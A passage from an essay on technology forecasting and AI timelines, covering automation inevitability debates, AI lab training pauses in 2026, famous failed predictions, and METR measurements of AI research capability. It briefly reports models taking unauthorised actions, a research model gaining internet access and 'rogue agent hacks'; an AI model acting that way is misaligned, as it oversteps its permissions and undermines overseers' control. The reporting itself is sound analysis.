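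Drago's best objection is that the claim about adoption cannot be proved wrong. Barnett and colleagues say that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a decisive advantage. If a technology is held back, they can say that its advantage was not decisive. To test the claim, someone would have to measure the advantage before finding out whether people adopted the technology.

Drago also thinks AI that assists people could compete with AI that replaces them, because more individuals would buy it and its makers would get faster feedback and improve it sooner. This seems reasonable while AI makes mistakes that people can catch. It is harder to see why customers would keep paying for a person as well if the AI could do the whole job alone for less. Drago admits he cannot guarantee his approach will work.

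In one of his arguments, he asks why Mechanize needs to recruit anyone if automation is inevitable. This does not refute the claim of inevitability, because something can be certain in the long run and still come sooner if more people work on it. Barnett and colleagues say that hastening automation is the only real choice anyone has, so they evidently do not believe that its date is fixed.

On the effects of automation, Drago quotes Barnett's own estimate, from earlier in 2025, of a roughly one-in-three chance that human wages would fall below subsistence within 20 years. Mechanize replies that people could live on investments, government payments or charity. That would depend on who owned the machines and how governments taxed them, so automation alone would not determine what happened to people without work.

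Other critics also concentrate on effects. One cites Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm and did not report an attack. Even if physicists were bound to invent nuclear weapons, whether a nuclear war began that night may have depended on his judgement. The same critic observes that Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but that it had much less effect in China because printers there needed thousands of characters. This example concerns adoption as well as effects. Another critic answers that movable type eventually prevailed and that automation will too, but that people can still decide who owns the machines and who benefits from them.

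*Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, compares automation to the end of the British Empire. Britain was going to lose its colonies eventually, but the effects also depended on how it lost them. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while hundreds of thousands of people died when India became independent. Speed also matters because a society that automates quickly has less time to prepare.

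None of these replies gives much reason to doubt that, if research continues, somebody will eventually build AI that can replace workers. Barnett and colleagues have a much weaker case about when that will happen, how widely people will use the AI, and how it will affect them.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also help make itself true. Merton named this the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, and his main example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear that it is failing and withdraw their money.

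Moore's law became partly self-fulfilling. From the early 1990s the American chip industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the manufacturing process would have to achieve, and by when, to keep chips improving on schedule. A company that makes equipment for chip factories has to start developing it years before it is needed. The company can take that risk if it expects its customers and other suppliers to be ready on the same date. Each company also expected its rivals to keep to the schedule, so it was under pressure to keep up.

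Sociologists have studied such effects in many other technologies. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and van Lente, 2006) describes how expectations attract money, guide research and coordinate people who never meet. Van Lente had earlier shown how a promise can become an obligation. Researchers announce that something will soon be possible, funders build it into their plans, and the researchers then have to deliver it. An essay that persuades engineers that automation is inevitable could speed it up in the same way.

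Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. Minsky and Papert thought that extending the perceptron to more layers would be "sterile", and as long as others agreed, fewer people had the money to test whether they were right.

Other forecasts help make themselves false. Kennedy's warning about nuclear weapons may have done so, because the fear he expressed built support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Rutherford's "moonshine" remark provoked Szilard into thinking about chain reactions. But Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission without Szilard's help, so the remark probably had little effect on the date of the discovery. It may have mattered more in 1939, when Szilard was ready to see what fission implied and warn the American government.

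But expectations cannot replace enabling conditions. In 1974, almost everyone in the American nuclear industry expected a huge expansion, but utilities went on to cancel many of the reactors they had ordered.

### Human cloning

Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning appears to be a genuine case of restraint. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell in 1996, and a Chinese team announced two cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries ban the cloning of people, and thirty years after Dolly nobody has produced a confirmed human clone.

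They reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint is weak evidence. This is a fair point, and cloning is also unreliable. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team implanted 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two live monkeys. Few parents or doctors would accept such odds for a child. Bans can evidently hold for decades when a technology is unreliable and offers little advantage, but companies are already earning tens of billions of dollars from AI.

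### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused some of their own work several times in 2026, under much stronger competitive pressure than anyone has faced over cloning.

| Company | What it paused | Cause | Length and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on models meant for release | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its next model might cross a danger threshold for hacking | Two weeks; ended |
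| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Some training of unreleased models | Incidents in which its models took unauthorised actions | Several weeks; ended |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Ended 1 October |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment | At least six weeks, until January; under way in early December |

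In an August statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*, OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Some effects will outlast the pause, as a new system for monitoring models would require 20 per cent more computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

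*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar causes at Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 kept believing it was in a simulation after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the date OpenAI's second pause ended but not the date it began. Reports date the incident to either 2 or 20 September, so the pause may have lasted about four weeks or less than two. OpenAI also halted the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

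The pauses of August and September are weak evidence of restraint because each followed a security failure, and pausing after a failure does not show a willingness to give up the technology. Anthropic's November delay is a better test because no incident forced it.

That delay is still small. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose that the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, or about 17 weeks, and that all progress stopped for six. At the end of the pause, the time horizon would be

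$$2^{-6/17} \approx 0.78$$

of what it would otherwise have been, or about a fifth shorter. The true effect must be smaller, because Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one model.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build more capable ones. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) notes that Amodei recommends a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days. He wants the law to require it of every company, which suggests he thinks competition limits what one company can do alone.

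Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and that it released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose by almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says its own September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it made the decision without knowing whether its rivals had similar standards.

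If these accounts are accurate, competition does not force a leading company to train its next model as early as it can. But Barnett and colleagues never denied that people can delay a technology, so a six-week delay does not contradict them. Their view would be harder to defend if a company kept waiting after a rival overtook it, or if governments held back for years.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. But he rejects the idea that AI's effects are fixed, and says the size of the risks depends on how people build and govern it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. That is much longer than the American lead over China,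 so such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Lifland wants the United States to pause first and then try to negotiate one.

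## What famous failed predictions prove

People who expect a long wait for human-level AI often point to experts who agree with them. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that expert doubt is little comfort, because experts have often called a technology remote shortly before it arrived. The philosopher Toby Ord made a milder version of this argument in *The Precipice* (2020). Both cite Rutherford's "moonshine", Fermi's "remote possibility" and Wilbur Wright, who said people would not fly for fifty years and flew two years later.

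Yudkowsky accepts that some technologies are fifty years away, but he argues that "fifty years" usually means the forecaster doesn't see how to do it, which can be true two years before a breakthrough as well as fifty. The date of the breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, and most experts in the field know less than that team. They also tend to judge a problem by how hard it is with their present tools. When he asked on Twitter how old a result in neural networks had to be before one graduate could reproduce it in a week, the most common answer was five years.

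Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had been agreeing that human-level AI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One chose Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, such as the earlier one about the trophy and the suitcase. Programs were getting 50 to 60 per cent of these right, and the researcher did not expect 80 or 90 per cent within two years. Programs reached about 90 per cent in mid-2019, so the forecast seems to have held, though not by much. Yudkowsky was more interested in the hesitation, since people who can rule things out for decades should find it easy to do so for two years.

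Ord concluded only that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, but "not to bet our lives against it". Rabi had made the same point to Fermi about a ten per cent chance.

### Flight

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published an argument against flying machines in October 1903. He imagined two machines of the same shape, one twice as long, wide and high as the other. The larger would weigh eight times as much but have only four times the wing area, so he thought machines big enough to carry people would be at a serious disadvantage.

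His geometry was right, but it does not rule out flight. The lift on a wing is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,v^2 S\,C_L,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the speed, $S$ the wing area and $C_L$ a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. If every length grows in proportion to $l$, weight grows as $l^3$ and area as $l^2$, so the speed needed to stay up grows only as $\sqrt{l}$. Newcomb's larger machine has to fly about 41 per cent faster. Whether it can do so depends on the engine and the wings, and he had no measurements that showed it could not.

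He had some recent evidence for his view. Two weeks before his article appeared, a piloted aircraft built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River at launch. Eight weeks after the article, the Wright brothers made four flights in North Carolina, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers had good reason to be discouraged that summer, because their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. In the autumn they built a small wind tunnel and measured the lift of many wing shapes themselves, and the glider they designed from the results flew well in 1902. If Wright made the remark when he said he did, the problem that discouraged him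 was measurable, but he had not yet measured it properly.

### The reply of 2020

*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to Ord and Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, largely accepts their conclusions but argues that their examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Rutherford, as already described, was speaking conditionally, and by "remote possibility" Fermi meant a ten per cent chance.

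The reply is that Wright recalled the remark after he had succeeded, and his success looks more impressive if he had once despaired. He may have invented or misremembered the remark, or made it in a passing mood. Even if he meant it, he said it privately to his brother, so it is weak evidence about the forecasts experts publish. His disappointing summer makes it more likely that he said it, but also that he said it in a passing mood.

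Yudkowsky also observed that most people learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. The reply objects that governments kept their development secret in wartime, while AI research in 2020 was fairly open. One reader answered that what matters is how open AI companies will be when the decisive advances come, which nobody could know in 2020.

The most serious objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky chose their examples by looking for failed predictions. Suppose experts confidently dismissed a thousand technologies and were right 99 per cent of the time. They would still have been wrong ten times, enough to fill a chapter with quotations. Anyone who looks for failures will find a handful whether experts are usually right or usually wrong, so the handful cannot show which is true.

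Readers defended the original argument in several ways:

- If Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard into thinking about chain reactions, forecasting is even harder than it seemed, because a forecast can have consequences that the forecaster never imagined.
- An expert who says "remote" and means ten per cent still misleads people. If experts do this routinely, the public cannot learn from their statements whether a technology is close.
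- Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely less than four years before he produced one. Whatever number he gave, he lacked most of the information he needed.
- Chosen examples can still be informative if the set they come from is small. If flight and nuclear weapons are among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2 per cent of important technologies took nearly everyone by surprise.

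The point about Fermi's wording is strong, although a listener can fix the problem by asking for a number, as Rabi did. Fermi's lack of information shows that the timing was hard to predict, but not that experts lean towards saying "remote". The argument from a small set is also sound, but it gives only a minimum of 2 per cent, while Yudkowsky claims that such surprises happen "very often".

One objection is that a critic can find a reason to exclude almost any failed prediction. The remedy is to apply the same rules to dismissals that turned out to be right. If private remarks and conditional statements don't count as failures, they shouldn't count as successes either.

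### Clarke's two failures

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described two ways experts wrongly dismiss technologies. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the vital facts are still undiscovered, and the expert does not consider that they might exist.

Clarke's examples of failed nerve include A. W. Bickerton, a chemist who had taught Rutherford in New Zealand. In 1926 Bickerton argued that no rocket could reach the Moon. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres a second, which requires about 15,000 calories per gram. Nitroglycerine releases about 1,500 calories per gram, so Bickerton concluded that it could not lift even itself out of the Earth's gravity, let alone a payload.

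The numbers are correct, but the fuel does not have to escape. A rocket burns most of its fuel near the ground and gives the energy to the small part that remains. If the exhaust leaves at speed $u$, the starting mass $m_0$ and the final mass $m$ of a rocket that reaches speed $v$ are related by

$$\frac{m_0}{m} = e^{v/u}.$$

With an exhaust speed of 3 kilometres a second, the rocket must start about 42 times as heavy as it finishes, ignoring gravity and air resistance during the ascent. Such a rocket is difficult but not impossible to build, especially if it drops its empty stages on the way. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation that gives this ratio in 1903, so Bickerton could have checked his conclusion.

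Clarke's example of failed imagination was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Comte was right that nobody could fetch a sample, but around 1860 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element produces its own pattern of lines in a spectrum of light. Astronomers could then identify elements in the Sun and stars from Earth.

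Anyone who repeats the calculation can catch a failure of nerve during the debate. Newcomb's mistake was mostly a failure of nerve. Nobody in 1835 could have shown Comte his mistake, because the necessary discovery had not yet been made, and the same was true of Rutherford's in 1933. A critic of Comte could only have said that "never" was too strong. Clarke's distinction does not help much in predicting when such discoveries will come, and a forecaster determined not to lack imagination can easily assume that they will all arrive on schedule.

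### Forecasts not chosen for their errors

A better way to judge forecasters is to score everything they predicted, or a sample not chosen for its mistakes. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight technical experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale, where 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true and 5 was labelled "What were they thinking?" A prediction counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

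About 45 per cent of the predictions passed. The best ratings went to cheap worldwide communication, widespread use of computers in business, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The worst went to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap missile defence.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, worked out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been in their hundred predictions. They said they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of them. They also listed less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent, so they presumably gave everything on the main list more than 83 per cent, which would make them extremely overconfident.

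The predictions' accuracy depended heavily on the subject. Albright's panel judged about 80 per cent of those about computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, had reached a similar view of the Hudson Institute's work. Anyone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected far too much change in materials, transport and medicine, and too little only in electronics. Albright advises forecasters to look for trends in which falling costs bring in more people, who then improve the technology further.

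Other collections also contain errors in both directions. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that American forecasters had expected too much of the systems for integrating factories in the 1980s and too little of the internet in the 1990s. Carie Mullins and her colleagues compared forecasts from many published documents with what happened. In a 2013 article led by Shannon Fye, they reported that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. Quantitative methods did better on dates than expert opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones.

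Muehlhauser then commissioned a second study from Mullins, published in 2018, that covered only long-range forecasts, but found it hard to learn much from the results. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) explains that old forecasters rarely stated their confidence, and that researchers seldom have a simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting only obvious things. Many predictions are also too vague to check. A 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to compare with the true figure of about 6.1 billion. A 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988 could be right or wrong, depending on what "reliable" means.

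Most of these collections are also of limited use in the argument about AI because they consist largely of predictions that something would happen. They measure how often enthusiasts are wrong, not how often sceptics are. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is an exception, because its sample of American predictions included some that things would stay as they were. Fewer than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true, and predictions of change and of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy. Expertise in the particular subject made no difference, and general technical expertise made little. These results don't support the idea that sceptical experts are unusually unreliable, but they also give little reason to defer to them.

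### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky wanted a sample of thoughtful people who had not become famous for correct forecasts. He chose the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. At his request, a company called Arb Research searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' non-fiction, and rated each prediction for accuracy and difficulty. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions and those for less than thirty years ahead.

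| Writer | All predictions correct | Predictions about technical capability | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let people contact friends anywhere on Earth. But he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983 and, perhaps by 2000, factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater.

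Karnofsky concluded that the three were mediocre but not hopeless, and that today's much more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. He had already argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, so he had a stake in the answer. The scores also depend on some generous choices. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions. Counting ambiguous cases as failures lowers Asimov's overall score from 44 to 35 per cent and Clarke's from 47 to 40.

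The software engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict with a different sample, Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Many of their predictions were too vague or too distant to judge. Of those he could score, Patrick Dixon got 10 per cent right, Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86 per cent for the same predictions. Luu counts a prediction as correct only if it came true as written, and he thinks Karnofsky was too lenient in accepting ratings such as "weakly true".

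*Dan Luu on futurist predictions* shows how much the scoring rule affects the number of predictions counted as true. Volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Three predictions count as true if the average rating must be below 1.5, six if the median must be 1, and fourteen if 1 only has to be the most common rating. The reply also objects to treating everything short of "true" as simply false. Predicting in 1960 that an unlikely event would happen in 2010, when it happened in 2011, is a much smaller mistake than predicting one for 1965 that still hasn't happened.

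Luu's strict rule better tests whether a forecaster's dates are reliable, while a looser one better tests whether the forecaster anticipated what would happen. By any of these rules, most of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were not clearly true. Luu also found that people with deep knowledge of a subject did better, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his nine predictions right. But Luu acknowledges that he chose his successful forecasters from memory, so this is weaker evidence than Wise's finding that expertise hardly mattered.

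### Driverless cars and radiologists

Some forecasts about AI have also been too early. According to Luu, Kurzweil expected self-driving cars by 2010 and then widespread use of them by 2019. In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's first paid robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in the passenger seat of each.

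Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was carrying paying passengers in several American cities, but its fleet was only a few thousand of the country's more than 280 million vehicles.

One reason for the delay is that a car which drives well in a demonstration may still be much more dangerous than a person. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of RAND, studied the problem in 2016. If a driverless fleet had the same death rate $\lambda$, the chance of it covering $m$ miles without a death would be $e^{-\lambda m}$. For that chance to fall to 5 per cent, the fleet must cover

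$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, even if the cars never kill anyone. Forecasters who had watched successful demonstrations tended to leave this requirement out of their predictions.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods had passed by the end of 2026, and hospitals still needed radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55 per cent since his forecast. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he thought he had been wrong about the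 timing but not the direction.

Hinton was partly right about AI's ability to read medical images. In MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more cancers than those who worked without it, and the number of scan readings fell by 44 per cent. But radiologists also choose which scans to do, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital needs somebody to take responsibility for a diagnosis. People remember Hinton's prediction as wrong about when AI would replace radiologists, but it was a reasonable prediction of what AI would be able to do.

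A writer who wanted to show that AI always disappoints could list failed predictions by Kurzweil, Musk and Hinton as easily as Yudkowsky listed those by Rutherford, Fermi and Wright. Both lists would have the same selection effect.

### What a verdict of "remote" is worth

Expert doubt should lower the estimated chance that a technology is near only if experts express it less often when the technology really is near. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with a 10 per cent probability that a technology will arrive soon. Experts call it remote in 80 per cent of cases where arrival is near, and in 95 per cent of cases where it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after hearing "remote" is

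$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.080}{0.935} \approx 8.6\%.$$

In this example, the verdict that a technology is remote is correct more than 90 per cent of the time, but it adds little information. Most of the technologies are not near, so someone who called all of them remote would be right nearly as often.

The result depends on how often experts notice that a technology is close. The table keeps the other two figures the same.

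| How often experts say "remote" when arrival is near | Probability after they say "remote" | Probability after they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 31% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |

Yudkowsky in effect claims that the top rows are realistic, at least for technologies that need a breakthrough. His examples show that experts sometimes call a technology remote when its arrival is near, but not how often they do. To find out, a researcher would have to choose technologies by arrival date, without knowing the forecasts about them, and then look up what experts had predicted a few years before each one arrived. The researcher would also need a list of technologies that had not arrived, to see how often experts had rightly called those remote.

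The right-hand column shows that experts who habitually say "remote" can still be informative when they stop. In the row with the 80 per cent figure, the probability falls by less than two percentage points when they say "remote", but triples when they don't.

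## How to judge an advanced AI scenario in advance

Expert doubt is weak evidence about timing, so it helps to work out what a scenario requires and how much of that already exists. In one scenario, AI systems will carry out AI research without human direction by the end of 2028, and each advance will speed up the next. Many of the shortest forecasts for human-level AI depend on something like this.

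### Fixing the scenario and the date

The scenario contains two claims that people often treat as one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes AI that can improve technology on its own, as well and as cheaply as human researchers, from a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI makes progress speed up even if a company adds no staff or chips.

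A scenario in which AI does all of a company's research and greatly speeds it up combines two developments, and either could happen without the other. AI might do all the research while improvements became harder to find, so that progress slowed down. Or AI might greatly speed up research while people still chose the questions. Because the scenario requires both developments, it cannot be more likely than the less likely of the two.

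An advanced AI scenario needs wording that someone could check. For example, it could count as having come true if, by 31 December 2028, AI systems in at least one company choose the research questions, run the experiments and decide what goes into the next model. People may still set budgets and stop the work. Progress must also be speeding up by more than the company's extra staff and chips can explain. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to check this.

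### The conditions

| Condition | Kind of obstacle | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes long engineering projects | Measurable gap | Time horizon |
| AI chooses good questions and abandons bad ideas | Possibly a missing discovery | Experts' grades for AI's research |
| Each improvement speeds up the next one enough | Measurable gap, but poorly measured | Research gained per step in capability |
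| Enough chips, data and electricity | Measurable gap | Growth in computing power |
| Companies and governments allow it | A decision | Laws, pauses and cancelled data centres |

Research judgement is the hardest condition to classify. It is a measurable gap if it improves steadily as models get larger and train for longer, and a missing discovery if it needs a new method. Nobody has yet measured the gap well.

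### Time horizons

The best-known indicator for engineering comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, at which it should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

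$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, and $\beta$ measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon, the length of task AI can complete, had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report that the best models' horizon had reached about a working week and was doubling every 3.6 months.

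About 25 months remained between that update and the end of 2028. Starting from 40 hours, the recent trend gives

$$40 \times 2^{25/3.6} \approx 4{,}900\ \text{hours},$$

or nearly two and a half years of full-time work. The older seven-month trend gives about 475 hours, or twelve weeks. Either would be enough for many research projects, but only at a 50 per cent success rate.

A model with a 40-hour horizon at a 50 per cent success rate cannot necessarily be left alone for a working week, because AI that works without direction needs to be more reliable. If $\beta$ is 0.8, an illustrative value, the same model has a horizon of seven hours at 80 per cent and less than eight minutes at 99 per cent. The curve may be a poor guide at such high success rates, and an agent that can check its own work gets more than one attempt.

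The measurements are also imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to estimate an upper limit. At recent rates, progress from 5 to 66 hours would take more than a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR acknowledge the problem in the title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

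Most of the tasks are also self-contained, and a program can check the answers. METR therefore included some that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

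### What AI companies report

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete real research tasks inside the company. These figures, from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, are self-reported.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which suggests a 50 per cent horizon of two or three hours on this work, far below METR's figure of a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data like these should replace benchmark trends and that the gap between the two is growing.

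Naam is right about the level, but the growth is still fast. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by this measure the horizon more than doubled in seven months. His claim of slower growth concerns the 80 per cent horizon, which is more relevant to unsupervised work. Success varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people remain a core part of its research.

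Staff estimates of their own productivity are much less reliable. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already warned that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as much code a day in mid-2026 as in 2024, but Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that this does not make research eight times faster.

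For an independent estimate, METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

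The estimate depends on some debatable choices. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes the work harder to check, but says publishing the details could help others go faster too.

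Even a true doubling would not mean that the scenario had begun, because people still controlled the research and Anthropic was still adding computing power. Anthropic's early-warning line is two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic told the public that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2", but Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR's reviewers agree in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but think those models may already have crossed the early-warning line.

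### A test of research judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can do open-ended research, a condition that benchmarks mostly leave out. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors. The people who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the results as they would a conference submission.

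Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical fault without help. The graders still rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. They began with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unused. AI reviewers repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

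When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and his co-author Arvind Narayanan had also argued publicly that AI will transform the economy slowly, although the team released the reviews so that others could check them. The largest uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. If companies can make most of that progress by improving scores that a program can check, agents with poor judgement could still contribute a lot.

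### Whether the feedback is strong enough

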